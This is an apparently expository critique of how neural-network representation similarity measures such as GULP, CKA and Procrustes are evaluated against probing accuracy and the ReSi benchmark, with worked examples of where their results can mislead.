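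Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe the result as evidence that GULP captures generalisation. This is misleading because the labels are unrelated to the images, so nothing learned from them generalises and the best prediction for any new image is 0. The experiment measures how differently two networks fit the noise in 5,000 labels.

They also conclude that the distance "retains its meaning in the context of a single prediction task". This is true for random labels because a random labelling has a component along every direction in which the two probes differ, so a single labelling averages over all of them. If the probes differ equally in $m$ directions, the sum of their squared differences on the training images varies between labellings with a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 4.5% for 1,000 directions. But a real task may lie along only a few of those directions, and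 its sum can then be far from the average.

The approximation also gets worse at very small $\lambda$. Suppose a probe with no penalty is trained on 5,000 random labels, using a layer with 4,096 Gaussian features, as many as the widest network in the experiment. The probe's predictions for new images have a variance of about $4{,}096/903$, or 4.5, but the formula gives $4{,}096/5{,}000$, or 0.8. So at the smallest penalties, the measured gaps may depend heavily on how badly the widest networks overfit.

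### Ages of faces

The 2022 paper's experiment closest to practical use is on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled with age. Boix-Adserà and colleagues kept the 37 ImageNet networks and the sample sizes, but replaced the random labels with the ages. They ran the experiment once because the labels are fixed.

The best $\lambda$ for GULP was near the one used in the probes, but not always equal to it. With probes at $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, GULP at the same $\lambda$ predicted the differences far better than the older measures. With probes at $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-2}$, GULP at $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ was only about as good as CKA and Procrustes.

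We should expect a mismatch like this if age depends mostly on features that the networks represent strongly. Take the two-feature networks A and B from before, and let C and D be the earlier pair that shares only a strong feature, $u_1$. If the task is to predict $u_1$ and the probes are fitted with $\lambda = 0.1$, the predictions of A and B differ by 0.07 and those of C and D don't differ. The GULP distance at $\lambda = 0.1$ puts the pairs in the opposite order, with 0.34 for A and B and 0.71 for C and D, because it also counts tasks that depend on the weak features. At $\lambda = 1$ the distances are 0.28 and 0.13, which matches the order of the prediction differences. For this task, the distance works better with a heavier penalty than the one used to fit the probes.

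GULP's clear lead at the two extreme penalties may have simpler causes. At $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, probes with up to 4,096 features and 5,000 faces fit a lot of noise in the ages, so the experiment partly repeats the random-label test. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty shrinks away most of each prediction, but networks that concentrate their variance in a few directions keep much more than the others. This difference in size affects GULP, but CKA divides it out. Neither effect would matter much at the penalties a careful engineer would choose, where GULP had no lead.

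The test also covers only one task. The 666 pairs are far from independent because each network appears in 36 of them, so a single unusual network could noticeably change the correlation.

### Logistic regression

Boix-Adserà and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with labels of 0 and 1, each equally likely, and a logistic classifier in place of ridge regression. GULP did no better than the baselines, which they see as a reason to look for a version designed for logistic regression.

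It isn't clear how much weight this deserves, because the paper's text describes the outcome as test accuracy, while the plot's caption describes it as differences in predictions. If the outcome was accuracy, every measure was bound to do badly. On random labels, each classifier is right about half the time on new images, whichever network it uses. If two classifiers disagree on a share $q$ of 3,000 test images, the difference between their accuracies is due to chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q/3000}$. This is 0.8 percentage points if they disagree on a fifth of the images and 1.3 if they disagree on half. Similar networks would have only slightly smaller differences in accuracy, and the noise would make that reduction hard to detect.

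The failure is more informative if the outcome was the difference in predictions. It would then be consistent with the algebra, since the logistic weights don't depend linearly on the labels and the identity $d_\lambda^2/n$ no longer applies.

### The tests of Ding, Denain and Steinhardt

In 2021, Frances Ding, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt proposed judging similarity measures by accuracy. Their paper, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, begins with the problem that CKA and PWCCA give conflicting results on basic questions, such as which layers of two networks are most alike. They wanted a measure to be *sensitive* to changes that affect what a network can do and *specific*, meaning unaffected by changes that don't.

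Ding and colleagues found problems with similarity measures in two simple checks. They first compared versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, that differed only in their random starting weights. PWCCA was not specific, because it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such networks than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. They then deleted the weakest principal components of BERT's last layer until its distance from the original exceeded the distance between two networks with different random starting weights. The CKA distance did so only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a linear probe for the sentiment of film reviews had already dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance did so after about 85% were deleted, and the PWCCA distance after about 55%.

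Their full procedure has three steps:

1. Collect many representations that differ in, say, layer or random seed, and give each one an accuracy score.
2. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For every other representation, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy, and report the rank correlation between the two.

The reference is the most accurate representation because distances from a poor one would be hard to interpret. Two poor representations can have the same accuracy and still make quite different mistakes.

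For the language tests, the average rank correlations were:

| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Questions and answers (QNLI), by probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Layer and seed | Film reviews (SST-2), by probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and seed | Film reviews (SST-2), by probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Shallow heuristics (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
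| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The last three rows concern whole models fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. HANS contains sentence pairs that models tend to get wrong if they rely on shallow cues. In the part used here, the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it, as with "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60% among models that were about equally accurate on ordinary MNLI pairs. The antonym and number tests are *stress tests* for other known weaknesses. The models' accuracies varied less on these tests, which may be one reason every measure did poorly.

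Procrustes was never far behind the leader, and Ding and colleagues favoured it for that reason.

### How GULP did on them

Boix-Adserà and colleagues ran GULP on three of these tests, using 3,857 MNLI sentence pairs to compute the distances. Across 120 representations (12 layers of 10 BERT models), GULP at large $\lambda$ had the highest correlation with probing accuracy of all the measures on both tasks. For accuracy on HANS, tested with 600 representations from 50 fine-tuned models, GULP did better at small $\lambda$ than at large $\lambda$. At small $\lambda$ it was among the best measures, together with CCA, PWCCA and Procrustes. The researchers state in their summary that GULP improves on those three, but their description of the plot doesn't support this.

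No single setting of $\lambda$ did best on both tests. Layer depth probably changes the strongest directions most, and a heavy penalty keeps those and drops the rest, which contain much of the noise from random seeds. On HANS, only the fine-tuning seed varies, and its effects seem to be in weaker directions. This would also explain why CKA, which mostly ignores weak directions, did better than PWCCA on the layer-depth tests and worse on HANS. A user has to know in advance which kind of difference matters, and the tests don't help with that.

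On the stress tests (800 representations from 100 smaller BERT models), all the correlations were low. Boix-Adserà and colleagues report that only GULP with $\lambda$ above 0.01 reached statistical significance. I wouldn't give that result much weight if it relies on the usual $p$-values, since Ding and colleagues had already warned that these are invalid here. The 100 models come from only 10 pretraining runs, so they are not independent, and the eight layers of one model share a single accuracy score. With 800 independent points, a correlation of 0.07 is significant at the 5% level. The threshold rises to 0.20 with 100 points and about 0.65 with 10.

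The two papers' HANS and stress-test results aren't directly comparable either. Ding and colleagues scored each layer separately and averaged the results. The GULP paper describes a single reference shared by all layers, so distances would vary with depth while the model's accuracy stayed the same. It also describes the HANS reference as having the "lowest" accuracy. This may be a slip, but if it is correct, the HANS tests also differ in their choice of reference.

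The paper does not report GULP's results on deleted components, but the trace formula indicates what they would look like. Apart from a small effect of rescaling, deleting a direction with shrinkage factor $f$ adds $f^2$ to the squared distance from the original. Deleting 600 directions of variance 0.0001 each, which together hold 6% of the variance, would give a distance of about 24 at $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ and 0.24 at $\lambda = 0.01$. GULP could therefore be as sensitive as CCA or as insensitive as CKA on this test, depending on $\lambda$.

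### The ReSi benchmark

The 2021 and 2022 tests covered few measures and, for language, only BERT. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader benchmark, with 24 similarity measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Its text models include SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

Two of ReSi's six tests compare networks that differ only in their training seed, and correlate similarity with the difference in the networks' accuracy or outputs. Three others use groups of networks trained in different ways: on partly random labels, on data with a planted shortcut (such as a coloured dot that reveals the class), or with different amounts of data augmentation. A good measure should give higher similarity scores to networks from the same group than to networks from different groups. The sixth test checks whether neighbouring layers of a network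 are more similar than distant ones.

GULP is one of the 24 measures, but only at $\lambda = 0$. For two layers of the same width, GULP at $\lambda = 0$ ranks pairs exactly as the mean squared CCA correlation does, and most of the comparisons in ReSi are between networks of the same design. The benchmark therefore mostly tests GULP as a form of CCA, without the penalty that distinguishes the two.

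The results for another measure in the benchmark, the *eigenspace overlap score*, support this reading. This score measures how much the spaces spanned by two sets of features overlap, and for centred layers of equal width it equals the mean squared CCA correlation. In Klabunde and colleagues' detailed results for one network per domain, the scores of the two measures differ by at most 0.05 in 14 of 18 cases.

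The next table compares GULP at $\lambda = 0$ with CKA on those three networks: GraphSAGE on a graph of Flickr images, BERT on film reviews, and the image classifier ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The rows for accuracy, outputs and layers give rank correlations. The other rows give a score that reaches 1 when the measure separates the groups perfectly.

| Test | GULP: graph, text, image | CKA: graph, text, image |
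|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.27, −0.36, 0.02 | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 |
| Output difference | 0.38, −0.30, 0.07 | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 |
| Random labels in training | 0.42, 0.28, 0.89 | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.43, 0.30, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.54, 0.33, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 |
| Order of layers | 1.00, 0.45, 0.53 | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 |

GULP does worse than CKA in most tests, and on BERT, pairs of models that it rates as closer tend to differ more in their outputs. Across the ten combinations of graph network and dataset, GULP's average correlation with output differences is about 0.15, compared with 0.19 for CKA and 0.26 for Procrustes.

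Much of the failure on text may come from having too few inputs. The film reviews are the SST-2 validation set, which has 872 sentences, and BERT has 768 features. At $\lambda = 0$, two unrelated layers of that width would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.88 on 872 inputs, which leaves little room for real differences. SmolLM2 has 2,048 features, more than there are sentences, so the unpenalised distance should be 0 for every pair. GULP has no score for SmolLM2 on this dataset, and Klabunde and colleagues attribute such missing scores to numerical instability.

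On MNLI, where there are nearly 10,000 sentence pairs, GULP looks better. Its correlation with output differences is 0.35 for BERT and 0.25 for SmolLM2, against 0.30 and 0.08 for CKA. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, is an exception, with −0.10 for GULP and 0.28 for CKA. But each correlation is based on only ten networks, or 45 pairs of networks, and a value below about 0.3 could easily be due to chance. A fair test of GULP on this benchmark would need several positive values of $\lambda$. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore the settings of individual measures.

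Their main finding is that no measure does well in every domain. CKA ranks first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best overall measure for images is a simple one that few researchers had used. It measures whether inputs keep the same nearest neighbours. Procrustes doesn't stand out, but it ranks in the upper half in every domain, so the favourable 2021 verdict has held up reasonably well. The CCA family, which effectively includes GULP at $\lambda = 0$, tends to do worse than measures based on alignment, Gram matrices or neighbours.

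### Later results

Researchers still use both sets of tests. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) reports the best results so far in several text and image settings of ReSi and on the 2021 tests of accuracy on unusual data. Its measures are variants of CKA and of distance correlation, a related statistic. Some combine several layers of a network. Others turn each Gram matrix into the transition matrix of a random walk between inputs and compare the walks after several steps.

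For linear CKA, the centred part of the transition table is a multiple of the centred Gram matrix. Taking $m$ steps raises this centred part to the power $m$, so every variance $s$ in the CKA formula becomes $s^m$. One step gives ordinary CKA, and more steps concentrate the comparison on the strongest directions. Lowering $\lambda$ in GULP has the opposite effect, bringing all directions closer to equal weight. Both methods let the user choose how much weak directions count, and the tests so far suggest that the right choice depends on the task.

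*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) goes beyond classification to study how models behave when they interact with each other. It reports consistent trends between this behaviour and representational similarity under four variants of CKA. This is encouraging for similarity measures in general, but the evidence for CKA doesn't extend to GULP at small $\lambda$, where the two measures can order pairs very differently.

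### What a correlation with accuracy can establish

A correlation with accuracy can show that a measure picks up differences that matter for one task, but it is a poor way to decide which measure is best. Two networks at a small GULP distance must have similar errors on every task of bounded size, but networks at a large distance may also have similar errors on the task at hand. Even for a perfect measure, a plot of accuracy differences against distance should therefore look roughly like a triangle, with only small differences at small distances and differences of all sizes at large distances. Pairs with a large distance and a small accuracy difference lower the rank correlation, even though they are consistent with a perfect measure.

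Almudévar and Ortega prove a general version of this asymmetry. If two representations contain the same information about a task, they also contain the same information about any coarser task derived from it. Networks that match on dog breeds also match on "dog or not", but the reverse needn't hold. Something similar holds for ridge probes by linearity. The prediction for a group of breeds is the sum of the predictions for the single breeds, so two probes that agree on every breed also agree on the group. A test on a coarse task therefore penalizes a measure for detecting a real difference on a finer one.

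The correlations of about 0.9 in the test with 120 BERT representations may mostly reflect depth. Probing accuracy there depends strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed, so a measure that ignored the activations and just counted how many layers apart two representations are would probably score well too. On HANS, where Ding and colleagues compared models one layer at a time, differences in depth can't raise the correlation, and the best correlation was 0.57.

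Low correlations may come from noise in the measured accuracies. If two networks are equally accurate in the long run but exactly one of them is right on 10% of the test inputs, the difference between their measured accuracies on 872 sentences has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points from chance alone. The accuracies of networks that differ only in their seed may not differ by much more than that. In the detailed ReSi results, the highest correlation between any measure and accuracy differences is 0.42 across all domains. Output differences are less noisy and closer to what GULP measures, and the best measures' correlations with them reach 0.63 for graphs, 0.56 for text and 0.45 for images.

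A better test of GULP would use many real tasks, fix $\lambda$ in advance, and record the largest prediction gap among pairs of representations within a given GULP distance. The age experiment measured the prediction gap, but on only one task.

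## Observations of trained networks

Researchers also compute distances between many trained networks and look for patterns, but they have no measured outcome to check the patterns against. Boix-Adserà and colleagues did this with digit classifiers, ImageNet models, networks at successive stages of training and the layers of BERT. The patterns are often neat, but some may come from the architecture, the choice of $\lambda$ or how the plot is drawn.

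### Width and depth on MNIST

The largest collection has 400 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with ten depths (1 to 10 hidden layers), ten widths (100 to 1,000 units) and four random starts for each combination. Boix-Adserà and colleagues computed distances between the last hidden layers on all 60,000 training images. They plotted the networks on a plane using *multidimensional scaling* (MDS), which places points so that the distances between them approximate the computed ones.

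At $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, networks are arranged on the map mostly by the rank of their features, the number of independent directions in which the features vary. Wide, shallow networks have the highest rank and form a halo around the others. Boix-Adserà and colleagues take this to confirm that CCA simply measures rank, but the halo may have more to do with how GULP adds up differences. If two networks have $k$ directions each and a mean squared canonical correlation of 0.5, their squared distance at $\lambda = 0$ is $k$. The distance is therefore about 32 for 1,000 directions and 10 for 100, although the CCA score is 0.5 in both cases.

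At $\lambda = 0.01$ the networks form bands by depth, as they do under the Procrustes distance. At $\lambda = 1$ the map looks much like the CKA map, which is also roughly ordered by depth.

Among networks of the same depth, the widest are the most alike. Boix-Adserà and colleagues infer that networks approach a shared representation as they get wider. This is plausible, but training may not be the only reason. In an untrained network with one hidden layer of $k$ units, each entry of the Gram matrix is, after scaling, an average of $k$ independent terms, so its variation between random initializations shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$. Two very wide networks of the same design therefore have nearly the same Gram matrix, and a small GULP distance at moderate $\lambda$, even before training.

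### Families of ImageNet classifiers

The ImageNet collection has 37 pretrained models, although some analyses use 36 or 32. It consists of 17 "ResNets" (14 of which are RegNets, a related design), 8 EfficientNets, 4 ConvNeXts, 3 MobileNets and 5 others. Boix-Adserà and colleagues fed each model 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the last hidden layers.

Every distance they tried separated the ResNets from the EfficientNets and ConvNeXts, and GULP at $\lambda = 1$ did so most clearly. To put a number on how compact a family is, they computed

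$$\text{ratio} = \left(\frac{\text{mean squared distance over all pairs of networks}}{\text{mean squared distance over pairs within the family}}\right)^{1/2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that members of the family are as far apart as networks in general, and a ratio of 4 means that they are typically a quarter as far apart. The ratios generally rose with $\lambda$, but the trained ConvNeXts were most compact at intermediate values of $\lambda$. The results for CCA, CKA and Procrustes resembled those for GULP at $\lambda = 0.01$.

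The ratio measures how compact a family is, not how well it is separated from other families, so two families that lie on top of each other can both score highly if the remaining networks are far away. The ratio is also relative, so a high value doesn't mean that the probes on two members of a family make similar predictions.

At $\lambda = 1$, a family can look compact even when its members have nothing in common. Suppose half the networks in a large collection have 5 equally strong directions, the other half have 400, and no two networks share any features. The typical distance between two networks is 0.53 within the first half and 0.07 within the second, because heavily penalised probes on 400 weak directions all give predictions close to zero. The second half would have a ratio of about 5. CKA would be 0 for every pair, so $\sqrt{1-\text{CKA}}$ would give both halves a ratio of 1.

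This effect could explain part of GULP's advantage over CKA at $\lambda = 1$, since there the two measures depend on nearly the same quantities, apart from the sizes of the Gram matrices. Dividing each network's kernel by its size before computing distances would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Untrained networks and unfamiliar inputs

In the most informative check in the 2022 paper, Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave 32 of the ImageNet architectures random weights, ten times each, and repeated the comparison. The ResNets, EfficientNets and ConvNeXts again formed separate clusters under every distance shown, and the clusters were most compact for CKA and for GULP at $\lambda = 1$.

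A cluster of trained networks is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same things. Architecture alone can produce a cluster, because it determines how a network mixes neighbouring pixels, rescales its activations and pools them before the last layer. The clusters that Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur found with the kernel version of the distance need the same control. To study learning, it would be more useful to compare each trained network with untrained copies and test whether training brings networks from different families closer together.

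Boix-Adserà and colleagues also fed the trained ImageNet models 10,000 handwritten digits, and then 10,000 photographs of faces. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the families still clustered, and the researchers concluded that GULP does not depend strongly on the input distribution.

That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The same families can appear on both maps even if many individual distances have changed, and a user who wants to swap one network for another needs the individual distances. Correlating the 666 distances computed on photographs with the 666 computed on digits would be a more direct test. The result for untrained networks also makes it less surprising that the clusters persist, since architecture can affect how a network represents digits and faces as well as ImageNet photographs.

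### How the plot and the penalty shape a cluster

The maps of the ImageNet models use t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together and gives little weight to long distances. The sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them are therefore unreliable. MDS takes long distances into account but also has to distort them. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart, so no flat map can correctly show ten networks that are all equally different.

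Hierarchical clustering, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues show below the maps, does not project the distances onto a plane, but it produces a tree for any set of distances, including random ones. It is safer to work with the distances directly, for instance by checking whether each network's nearest neighbour belongs to its own family. The results need to be compared with chance, because a randomly chosen neighbour would belong to the same family 44% of the time for a ResNet but only 6% of the time for a MobileNet.

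Choosing $\lambda$ by the clarity of the clusters is circular if the aim is to show that the distance recovers known families. The clearest map may also describe probes that nobody would fit. At $\lambda = 1$, the map shows little more than the strongest directions. For someone who plans to fit probes with a light penalty, the map for that penalty is more useful, even if its clusters are less clear.

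### Distances during training

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained 16 copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Over 50 epochs (passes through the training data), they tracked the average distance between the copies on 3,000 images, divided by its value before training.

At larger $\lambda$, GULP fell smoothly during training. At small $\lambda$, it highlighted differences midway through, around epoch 25. CCA, CKA and the other baselines changed little or rose briefly. Boix-Adserà and colleagues interpret the smooth fall as a sign that GULP at large $\lambda$ detects intrinsic properties rather than effects of the random seed.

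Some convergence is expected, since all 16 networks learn to separate the same ten classes. But the distance at large $\lambda$ can also fall because the probes' predictions get smaller. For example, at $\lambda = 1$, the distance between two unrelated networks is 0.71 if each has all its variance in one direction. If training spreads the variance of each evenly over nine directions, the distance falls to 0.42, even if the networks still have nothing in common. CKA is not affected by such changes in size and changed little in the experiment, so shrinking predictions may account for part of the fall in distance.

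### Layers of language models

Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared all the layers of the ten BERT models from their probing-accuracy test. On the maps, each model's layers lie along a line in order. At small $\lambda$, the early layers of the ten models group together, while the later layers are far apart. As $\lambda$ grows, the later layers group together too, and the ten lines run side by side.

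The models may share their strong features at every depth but differ in the weaker features of later layers. The later layers could also be far apart because they have more usable directions, as with the wide MNIST networks. The order of the layers is partly built into the architecture, since each BERT block adds its output to its input, which makes neighbouring layers similar. An untrained BERT would be a useful control here too.

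GULP at $\lambda = 0$ scored only 0.45 on BERT in the layer-order test by Klabunde and colleagues, which seems to contradict this result. The low score is more likely to come from inverting nearly singular covariance matrices than from the distance itself, because the closely related eigenspace overlap score reached 0.92 on the same test.

Recent work on larger language models mostly uses other measures. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) lists CKA, representational similarity analysis (RSA), normalised Bures similarity and the overlap of nearest neighbours. RSA correlates two networks' tables of distances between inputs. For features with total variance 1, normalised Bures similarity equals $1 - d_{\text{Proc}}^2/2$, where $d_{\text{Proc}}$ is the Procrustes distance.

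The same paper examines which linguistic properties explain why models agree. A prediction-based distance suits this question well because a researcher can replace the white tasks with linguistic ones, such as identifying parts of speech, and see which ones the probes differ on.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses linear CKA at the last token of each problem to compare all 91 pairs of 14 language models. It groups the problems by how many models solve them, and splits each model's layers at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the answer will be correct. It concludes in its subtitle that models can agree on representations but disagree on reasoning. This is compatible with what CKA measures, since two models can have a high CKA because they share a few strong directions, yet differ in the weaker ones that a particular problem requires.

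Comparing whole models also requires a choice of layers. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* computes CKA for every pair of layers and, in its main analysis, averages the results. This average can be below 1 even for a model compared with itself. For example, it is 0.75 for a model with two layers that have a CKA of 0.5 between them. Khandait and Gerken, who combine several layers into one comparison, found that the best choice of layers depends on the purpose. For BERT and the larger SmolLM2, layers spread across the network best tracked differences in accuracy, while the deepest layers best tracked differences in outputs.

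Anyone applying GULP to these models would have to choose $\lambda$ with particular care, because in many language models a few units have far larger activations than the rest. If one direction holds 99% of the variance in a layer of 4,096 features, the others hold about 0.0000024 of it each. A probe at $\lambda = 0.01$ then keeps only about 0.02% of each of them, so the distance depends almost entirely on the first direction.

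### The same decoding from differently organised units

A more basic objection is that two networks can support the same predictions while their units are organised differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Johannes Bertram and colleagues tested this by varying the organisation. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and treated the 800 units before the output layer as a neural population. In half of the networks, an extra term in the training loss made units that preferred the same digit respond more similarly, so the units formed specialised groups.

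To compare the organisation of units, Bertram and colleagues represent each unit as a point, placed according to its responses to the inputs. They then measure how well the shapes of two such clouds match, using the *Gromov–Wasserstein* distance. With 20 random starts for each kind of network, the average similarities to the baseline were:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with grouped units |
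|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly. Only the last measure differed significantly. The grouped networks also had more connections between units with the same preferred digit.

The evidence that the two kinds of network behave differently is weaker. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the grouped ones 28.2%, but the difference was not significant at any single level of heavy blur. The standard measures of similarity to the baseline also fell when the researchers made the extra term five times as heavy, CKA to 0.94 and RSA to 0.90.

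Bertram and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings from mice. They selected about 100 neurons, either spread across the whole range of response types or in ten tight groups. For the retina, CKA with the full population was 0.97 for the spread-out neurons and 0.98 for the grouped ones. The one exception they noted was a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose accuracy in the primary visual cortex fell from 0.80 to 0.20. This drop is uncertain because there were only five samples of each kind and the standard deviation was 0.40. In another visual area, the classifier's accuracy rose from 0.87 to 1.

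They did not test GULP, and its result at small $\lambda$ could differ from CKA's because GULP gives weak directions more weight there. But the objection still applies in principle. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated units, $u_1$ and $u_2$, with equal variance, and a second has the units $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$. The second is a rotated copy of the first, so the GULP distance between them is zero at every $\lambda$. Deleting the first unit removes $u_1$ completely from the first network, but after the same deletion in the second network, a linear probe can still recover half the variance of each of $u_1$ and $u_2$.

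This difference doesn't matter to someone who only fits ridge probes to frozen features, because both networks give the same predictions for every task. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the prediction-based view, which isn't about mechanism, but it does count against treating a small distance as evidence that two networks compute their features in the same way. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that their extra loss term changed how sharply units respond as well as how they group, and that nobody has yet checked the Gromov–Wasserstein measure against known circuit differences between systems.

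Changing the predictor or the inputs can reveal some of the differences. A probe penalized on the sum of its absolute weights, instead of their squares, needs a total weight 41% larger to reproduce $u_1$ from the rotated units, so its predictions can differ between the two networks. To compare the networks on blurred digits, the distance should be computed on blurred digits. But a researcher who wants to delete units, or trace how they are connected, has to examine the units themselves.
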